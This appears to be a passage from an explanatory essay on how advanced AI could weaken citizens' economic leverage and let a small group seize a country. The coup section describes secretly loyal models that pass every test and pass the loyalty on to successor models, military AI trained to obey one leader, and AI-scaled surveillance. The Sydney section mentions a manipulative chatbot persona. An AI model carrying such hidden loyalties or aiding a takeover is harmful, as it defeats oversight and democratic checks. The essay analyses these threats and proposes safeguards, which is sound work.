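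History supports the first two premises well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators have also needed people, at least to staff the police and the army. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) adds that the rich countries built their welfare states to prevent the socialist revolutions that industrialisation threatened to cause.

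The third premise is a forecast about technology. The last premise is the most doubtful, because people also protect those who have no economic leverage. For example, most societies spend a great deal on severely disabled people without expecting a return. But the taxpayers who care about them still have leverage.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend much less than others on their people's work. A rentier state gets much of its income from selling a natural resource, usually oil, so it has less need to tax its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in this position.

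Political scientists disagree about how rentier states treat their people. Some expect rulers to buy loyalty with generous public services, while others expect them to keep the money and neglect everyone else. There are examples of both. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970 and later had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

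Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. They argue that the ruler of an oil state will usually share the money with a small circle unless a credible threat of revolt makes welfare spending worthwhile. So Oman's people had leverage even though the state hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with autonomous drones. They also point out that a ruler who grants welfare under threat can withdraw it once the threat has passed.

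Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI income affects countries the way oil income does, established democracies have a good chance of staying democratic.

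The comparison with oil states may make AI look either too dangerous or too safe. It may exaggerate the danger because oil states have other troubles, such as civil wars and unstable prices, and in some of them bad government may have caused the dependence on oil by preventing other industries from growing. It may understate the danger because, by Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway still needs Norwegians to pay most of its taxes and run its ministries, so we cannot infer from its success what would happen in a state that needs almost nobody.

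### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation step by step. Kulveit and colleagues say people keep these systems working for them both deliberately, as when they vote or boycott a company, and as a by-product of taking part in them. They think people underestimate the second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen what happens without it.

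In the economy, people influence what businesses produce both as customers and as workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers get their money from work. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's spending unless governments redistributed far more than they do now. Competition would push businesses to automate, because a firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would give employers more reason to automate.

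Culture has also depended on people. Harmful beliefs and customs can spread, but a community ruined by them will usually die out or lose to its rivals, and the beliefs go with it. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without a healthy community to support it. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users published their conversations with it, which became part of later models' training text, and models from other companies now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

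The state depends on people to pay taxes, provide security and apply the law. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can decline to enforce a cruel rule. AI replacements might not refuse, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, they might become too complicated for people to use without its help.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can spread damage to one another as easily as they can keep each other in check, as when voters make the state protect workers. The tobacco industry used its profits to sway both governments and public attitudes for decades. A company that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise lobby for laws that made replacing them easier and pay for advertising that made it popular, then use the extra profits to do more of both.

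Citizens could lose bargaining power without anyone planning it, unlike in a deliberate seizure of power. A manager might replace ten clerks because a competitor did, a minister might automate the tax office to save money, and a lonely person might choose an AI companion because it seems kinder than the neighbours. Each decision may make sense for the person making it, even if nobody would have chosen the combined result.

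In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well but control a shrinking part of the economy. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing although they have little influence over the countries they live in. In the more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

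The milder outcome follows fairly naturally if AI replaces most human work. The extreme one requires much more, because governments would have to let their citizens starve in a very rich economy, and somebody or something would have to want what the businesses produced. Drago and Laine answer that the powerful would have expensive goals, such as colonising Mars. That explains who might buy the output, but not why they would refuse to spend a small part of their wealth to keep people alive.

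*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption needs a defence, because mass unemployment could set off a financial crisis or a political revolt, and either might stop companies from building the next generation of data centres.

### How the intelligence curse differs

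According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. Governments pay for schools because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies provide free meals because programmers can leave for a competitor. Under what they call the intelligence curse, AI brings in the money instead, so governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people, who then lack the money to demand anything.

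In this account, some humans stay in charge, at least for a while. The owners of AI companies and the rulers who tax them do very well, and everyone else suffers. Carvalho shares a similar concern and asks who will control the people who control the AI. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners and rulers could lose control too, because they would hand over more and more decisions to systems that work too fast for anyone to supervise.

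The proposed remedies also differ. Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps people economically useful, and they want democratic institutions strong enough to share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and coordinating between countries. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since countries that ignored them would grow faster. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

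### How a machine caps a wage

Even if everyone could still find a job, AI could make the job pay very little. Suppose a machine can do an hour's worth of a person's work for a cost c, and customers will pay an extra amount p to have a human do it. The most an employer will pay for the hour is:

highest wage = c + p

A translator charges $40 an hour, and a machine can do an hour's worth of the same work equally well for $5. Clients who don't care who does the translating have no reason to pay the translator more than $5 an hour. If the machine's cost falls to 50 cents, the most they have reason to pay falls to 50 cents too. Translators may still find work at that wage if there aren't enough machines to do every job, but they couldn't live on it.

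The cap applies only if the machine can do the whole job. Suppose instead that a translator has to check each machine translation, and can check in one hour a text that once took four hours to translate. The client used to pay $160 for that text, or $40 an hour. The machine's draft costs $20, so the client could pay up to $140 for the hour of checking without being worse off. Competition between translators would push the fee well below $140, but it could easily stay above $40 if cheaper translation attracted many new clients. Without new clients, there would be work for only about a quarter as many translators.

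New kinds of work have the same effect, because machines don't cap wages for work they can't do. After earlier waves of automation, people moved from manual tasks to mental ones. Carvalho worries that if machines take over mental tasks too, people may have no other kind of work to move to.

A preference for human service also raises the cap on human wages. If a machine tutor costs $5 an hour and parents would pay $25 more for an equally good human, the human can earn up to $30. Drago and Laine reply that this preference is worthless if parents have no income and the state has no reason to fund schools. Somebody does have to be able to pay, but the owners of the machines would still have money, and they might hire human musicians, cooks and nurses. Those workers would have much less leverage than a workforce that the whole economy depends on.

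Wages can also rise for years before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow while machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. Healthy wages today would therefore be weak evidence about wages once automation is nearly complete.

### Work in 2026

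In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of economy-wide job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 16%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

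The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put the more exposed occupations at about 89. AI is also not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies, which employ many young programmers, cut hiring.

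A Swedish study compared jobs within the same employer, so a downturn that hit some companies harder than others could not explain its results. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to generative AI fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones. The researchers attributed the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to the weak economy.

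*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, covers hiring and departures in France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29, comparing March 2026 with November 2022.

| Permanent contracts | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Contracts ending | Down 23% | Down 6% |

For every 100 people who used to start and every 100 who used to leave jobs in the most exposed occupations, 72 now start and 77 leave. These occupations therefore lose five people, rather than the 28 that the hiring figures alone would suggest. This fits Bergeaud and colleagues' finding that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The drop in hiring hurts people who don't yet have a job. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate the drop at about 75,000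 permanent hires a year, in a country with roughly 30 million people in work.

In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). The results may differ because the countries do, or because researchers counted different jobs as exposed. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely in which occupations they rate as vulnerable.

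Labour's share of income is a more direct measure of what workers as a group are losing. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of the American economy for over a century. Some estimates are now nearer 55%, though they differ in how they count income such as the earnings of the self-employed, and much of the decline came before LLMs. The argument about leverage concerns a share approaching zero. A fall of five points over a couple of decades is very small by comparison, and nobody has shown how much of that fall AI caused.

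### Votes without wages

The most obvious objection is that a person's vote counts the same whether or not they have a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. If AI made most people unemployed, they would have enough votes to elect a government that taxed the owners of AI.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens might find those laws too complex to criticise. A government that needed neither its people's taxes nor their cooperation would also lose less by taking away their rights. Pensioners are therefore an imperfect comparison, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day and who could strike or refuse orders if the government stopped holding elections.

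This reply shows that the right to vote would be less secure, but not that people would lose it. Courts, constitutions and the habit of obeying election results do not disappear when wages fall, and the study of oil discoveries suggests that established democracies can survive a large change in where the state gets its money. Much would depend on whether humans still staffed the army and the police.

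### Spreading the ownership of AI

A government could also replace lost wages by taxing AI profits or giving every citizen shares in AI companies. The cost might be low relative to owners' income if AI made the economy much larger. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year and workers get 60. AI then triples output to 300, but labour's share falls to 5%, or 15 units. To restore workers' old income, the government has to raise 45 units from the 285 that go to owners, a tax of about 16%.

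However, those workers would receive 20% of the economy's income instead of 60%. They would be as well off as before but have much less power relative to the owners, which is the milder form of disempowerment.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would impose the tax, because a country that did so could fall behind those that let their AI companies keep the money. Carvalho expects elites to oppose a basic income once they no longer need workers. Kulveit and colleagues make the deeper objection that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would rely on the government for their income, and the government would no longer rely on them for taxes.

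Shares would give people more independence than monthly payments, because a government can cut a benefit in its next budget but would have to confiscate property to take shares away. Shares still need courts to protect them, and they don't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the objections from Carvalho and from Drago and Laine mostly concern a time when workers have lost their leverage. Citizens have plenty of leverage now, so they would do better to demand broad ownership before AI replaces most work.

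### Slow adoption and cheap AI

How much time citizens have depends partly on how quickly businesses adopt AI. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and many businesses are still working out what to do with AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those firms had already seen productivity gains. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 35.9% of workers in Canada had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous year. The figure was 65.6% in professional and technical services but 16.3% in hotels and restaurants.

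Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about gradual change, so slow adoption doesn't refute it. Slow adoption gives voters longer to respond, but it can also make the problem harder to notice, since no single year looks like an emergency. The French firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and an effect on jobs that Genre and Parpais describe as moderately negative. AI could also spread faster than electric motors did, because a business can rent it by the hour without rebuilding anything.

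A more hopeful objection is that cheap AI will make ordinary people more powerful. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could get good legal advice, and a small union could analyse a company's accounts as well as the company does. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so no single company could easily deny people this help. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates to represent individuals' interests in negotiations and politics.

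The tenant's landlord would have AI too, and probably more of it. Carvalho also argues that the danger to democratic institutions does not depend on whether the leading AI companies face competition. If anyone can run a machine that does a clerk's work for 50 cents an hour, the clerk's labour is worth 50 cents an hour, however many companies sell the machine. Cheap AI could help the clerk win a lawsuit or organise a campaign, but a strike would be useless because the employer could use the machine instead.

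## Could a small group use AI to take lasting control of a country?

A small group could not take lasting control of a modern country with today's chatbots. The argument that AI might make this possible is about far more capable systems that could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials with little human help. Nobody has built such systems, so the argument depends mostly on reasoning about what protects governments from coups now and whether AI would weaken those protections.

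LLMs can already do some of the work that taking control of a country would require. They write propaganda, sort through huge amounts of text and carry out long computing tasks as agents. They also find weaknesses in important software, which would help someone trying to break into a government's systems. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Grok's South African episode suggests that very few people may be able to change a model for all its users. But LLMs do not supply physical force, and every government still relies on people to run its army and ministries.

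### Why coups need so many people

For a coup to work, officers have to pass on its leader's orders, soldiers have to obey them or at least stay in their barracks, and officials have to keep collecting taxes under the new rulers. Any of these people can refuse or warn somebody, which is probably one reason mature democracies almost never have coups, as Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought observes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

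If each of n people in a plot has a chance p of refusing or talking, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a plot independently has a 5% chance of breaking ranks, a plot of 100 people has a 0.6% chance of holding together, while a plot of five has a 77% chance. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a plot would be much more likely to hold together if machines did most of the work and fewer people were needed.

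*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to take control of a country. In the least secretive, a head of state has the army's AI systems trained to obey him or her personally. Human soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, but a drone trained this way would not. Generals, legislators and the developer's staff could still object before the systems were in use, so the method suits a leader who already dominates these groups.

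Someone could also make a model secretly loyal to one person. It would behave lawfully in every test but serve that person when it mattered, so nobody would know to object. Hadshar adds that such a model could pass the loyalty on to models it helped build, including ones the army later adopted. For now, many engineers work on each leading model and could notice the tampering, but that protection would shrink if AI replaced them too.

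The other possibility is that a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Today a government can hire lawyers, security experts and analysts who are about as good as any that plotters could hire. If the plotters' AI were far better at planning and hacking than anyone else's, those experts might miss the plot. The plotters might not need their own weapons, because they could hack into the army's systems and disable or take control of them.

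A small group would not need to control the whole army either. Hadshar points to past coups in which a few battalions took power by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

Copies of one model will also mostly respond alike to an order, whereas among a thousand human soldiers, some will probably refuse a shocking one. If the developer has trained the model well to refuse unlawful orders, a plotter cannot go from unit to unit looking for a willing one, so the country may be safer than it was with human soldiers. But if somebody has corrupted the model, every unit may obey an unlawful order.

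### How control could last

Dictators often lose power to their own insiders, and sometimes to crowds, but either group has to organise without being caught. Watching everyone used to take an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on a larger number of informants. AI could do this work instead. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes the danger using Orwell's *1984*, although in the novel it is people working for the state who watch citizens through their television screens.

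Suppose a government records 16,000 words a day from each of 16 million people, or about 320 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, a model could process them all for $32,000 a day. Acting on the results would be harder. If one person in 1,000 is plotting against the government, and the model flags 90% of plotters and 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 174,000 people, 92% of them innocent. A cruel government might arrest them all, but it would still need human or machine police to do it.

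A group that controls information could have less need to arrest people. In Hadshar's hypothetical scenario, the American government puts all AI development under one council, and a company called Apex holds three of its nine seats and supplies its AI advisers. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models forecast economic collapse if the merger fails. When citizens ask their own AI assistants, mostly built by the two merging companies, the assistants also produce arguments for the merger.

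In Hadshar's scenario, the same few models write the government's briefings and answer the public's questions, so Apex doesn't need to flood social media with fake posts. Quiet steering had little effect on the participants in Velez and colleagues' study, who had plenty of other sources, but hardly any independent sources are left in Hadshar's scenario.

Elections could continue while a small group took control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described an America in which voters grow richer and elect whoever offers them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Taking control this way would be easier if people had already lost the leverage their work gives them, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen without anyone planning it.

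The same technology could strengthen citizens instead. Page suggests that people could use AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements. But those agents would have to come from someone the politician didn't control.

### Could a company overpower a state?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a small group could take lasting control of a country if its lead over other AI developers grew fast enough. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) starts from the premise that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them, and armies may eventually depend on it too. If one company's AI became far better than all the others, only that company's own systems could adequately defend against it. The company could sell the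 government AI that was loyal to the company's chief executive, or keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

The leading companies are only months apart today, so the argument depends on that gap coming to matter much more. Suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to speed up research tenfold, and its nearest rival is three months behind. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made

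10 × 3 = 30 months

of progress, measured at the old pace. The rival then speeds up as well and needs only three months to reach the leader's present position. It is still just three months behind, but its opponent's AI is two and a half years better. With a twofold acceleration, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the gap would be worth only six months of progress at the old pace.

The tenfold figure is invented, and nobody knows whether research could speed up that much. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. rahulxyz (2026) quotes the passage in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* but advises readers to ignore what the laboratories say about AI's risks, because they have kept accelerating while claiming to be alarmed. METR's findings at Anthropic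 give Amodei's claim some outside support.

Even a company with a large lead would have to turn it into control of the country before its rivals caught up. Hacking and persuasion might take days or weeks. Weapons usually require factories, materials and testing grounds, which are slow to assemble and hard to hide from a government that is looking for them. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could plausibly develop advanced weapons quickly. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument, because intelligence helps much more with designing a weapon than with getting the materials to build it.

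People in the industry openly discuss such outcomes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly described three ways the development of superintelligence could end, including one in which a single company shuts out all the others and can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the processors that AI runs on (The News International, 2026, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames*). Altman is well placed to know what the companies are trying to build, but not necessarily to judge whether one of them could defeat a state.

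Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's article, thought a government was more likely to nationalise AI companies, at least partly, and choose their models' values. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. Nationalisation would stop a company from overpowering the state, but it would give the head of government the strongest AI systems.

### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by nonplus, a post on the forum LessWrong from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

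Most of the risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because a company has to overcome its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

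To find out how much these scenarios add to the overall risk, we have to multiply the 23% by the chance that both conditions hold:

contribution = 0.23 × P(superintelligence) × P(alignment solved, given superintelligence)

The table shows the result for some illustrative chances.

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Contribution to the overall risk |
|---|---|---|
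| 90% | 80% | 17% |
| 70% | 50% | 8% |
| 50% | 30% | 3% |

With the chances in the middle row, company leaders acting alone would contribute about 3%. The table omits cases in which the conditions fail. For example, a small group might take over with AI that falls short of superintelligence, so the total chance of such a takeover is somewhat higher than these figures. If alignment failed, AI systems that ignored their owners' intentions could be at least as dangerous as systems that followed them.

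These are the judgements of one author, nonplus, who gives wide ranges and describes the estimates as a mixture of gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model can keep the guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence that they are right. There is little data to contradict someone who finds 5% or 50% more plausible.

The estimate is also for control of the whole future, not of one country. Hadshar points out that even the most powerful government today doesn't make all the world's important decisions, so a group that seized it would still be far from controlling the whole future. A small group is therefore probably more likely to use AI to seize some country than to end up controlling everything.

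### Reasons to doubt it

Rival powers are the most obvious obstacle to control of the whole world. The United States and China dominate AI, according to Digital Journal's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026), and both have nuclear weapons. Neither would quietly accept the other's permanent supremacy. But foreign rivals do much less to protect citizens from their own ruler, as the history of the Soviet Union shows. Rivalry may even make a coup easier, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to give its army AI systems before testing them properly.

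States' control of armed force is a strong reason to doubt that a company could take over by itself. But it does not stop a president or prime minister who already commands the army, which is why most of the risk in the November estimate comes from those leaders.

The most general objection is that AI will change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity, will take decades to transform the economy. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, no company would quickly gain power over the world from a private breakthrough, and institutions would have time to adapt.

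Rapid technical progress since 2025 does not refute this argument, which is about adoption, and surveys of businesses still find patchy use. But the argument is a weaker reply to fears of a coup, because someone planning one needs AI in only a few places, such as the armed forces, the police and communications. The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic also suggest that armies may not be especially cautious about adopting AI.

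Hadshar accepts that power might stay widely distributed even without special efforts. AI-accelerated research might stall, letting slower developers catch up, or competition might give many groups equally good systems. Most powerful people also have a strong interest in preventing a takeover, since they would probably lose out to whoever succeeded.

Other critics think these scenarios distract from the power that companies already have. Legislators who spend time on hypothetical coups have less time for the AI systems that employers and government offices already use. Brennan and colleagues similarly argue that promises of superhuman AI help companies avoid regulation.

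The criticism fits companies' publicity better than it fits research on coups. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration, so they can't be diverting much effort from other work. Hadshar's profile also starts from the present, when almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Power could therefore become much more concentrated than it is. Independent inspection of AI systems would help with both problems.

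### The dispute of November 2026

People could also hand over control willingly. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) described a debate over whether humans should step aside for superintelligent AI. Some people at Anthropic reportedly thought that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

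Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, Axios reported (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

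None of these leaders publicly argued for letting AI govern, so they disagreed less than the headlines implied. They were also competitors, and each had an interest in looking like the one who would keep people in charge.

Whether machines should govern people is hard to separate in practice from whether they should do more work and make more decisions on their own, though Castro treats these as two questions. An official who must approve 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. The official keeps the legal authority, but whoever trained the model has more influence over the decisions. A small group that had secretly trained the model to favour its interests could gain a good deal of power without a coup or an openly agreed handover.

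### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Several proposals would preserve the checks that a small group would need to remove.

| Proposal | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to obey the law instead of its owner | It could refuse to take part in a coup | A ruler may control the law, or the people who interpret it |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | Outsiders could discover tampering before an army used the model | A well-hidden loyalty might pass every test |
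| Sell outsiders any model a company uses internally | No company could keep the best AI to itself | Criminals and hostile states could buy it too |
| Give several branches of government the best AI | Courts and legislators could keep up with the executive | Every branch might get the same corrupted model |
| Keep several companies equally capable | Each could help defend against the others | A closer race leaves less time for safety work |

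Cotra favours companies selling the models they use internally and training AI to obey the law, and says both would require a third party to check that companies complied. A company could hide a better model from its customers, so the inspector would need to see what the company had trained and what its staff were using, as well as what it sold. That is a lot of access, and the public would still learn little if companies could redact the inspector's reports, as Anthropic redacted METR's.

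According to a summary of the interview by Qureshi, the ideas that appeal to Hadshar include giving several branches of government the best AI. This extends the old constitutional principle of dividing power so that one branch can resist another. The branches could avoid the weakness in the table by buying from different developers, if several good ones still existed.

Restrictions on AI can also make the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would itself concentrate power. It would also leave fewer companies for a would-be ruler to win over. Hadshar points out that officials who want more power may remove a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient.

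The White House has since set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out its September accord with AI developers. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could spread good security practices and make it harder for a rogue employee to tamper with a model. But it would be a poor check on the companies' leaders, who would help run it, or on a president, to whom the director reports.
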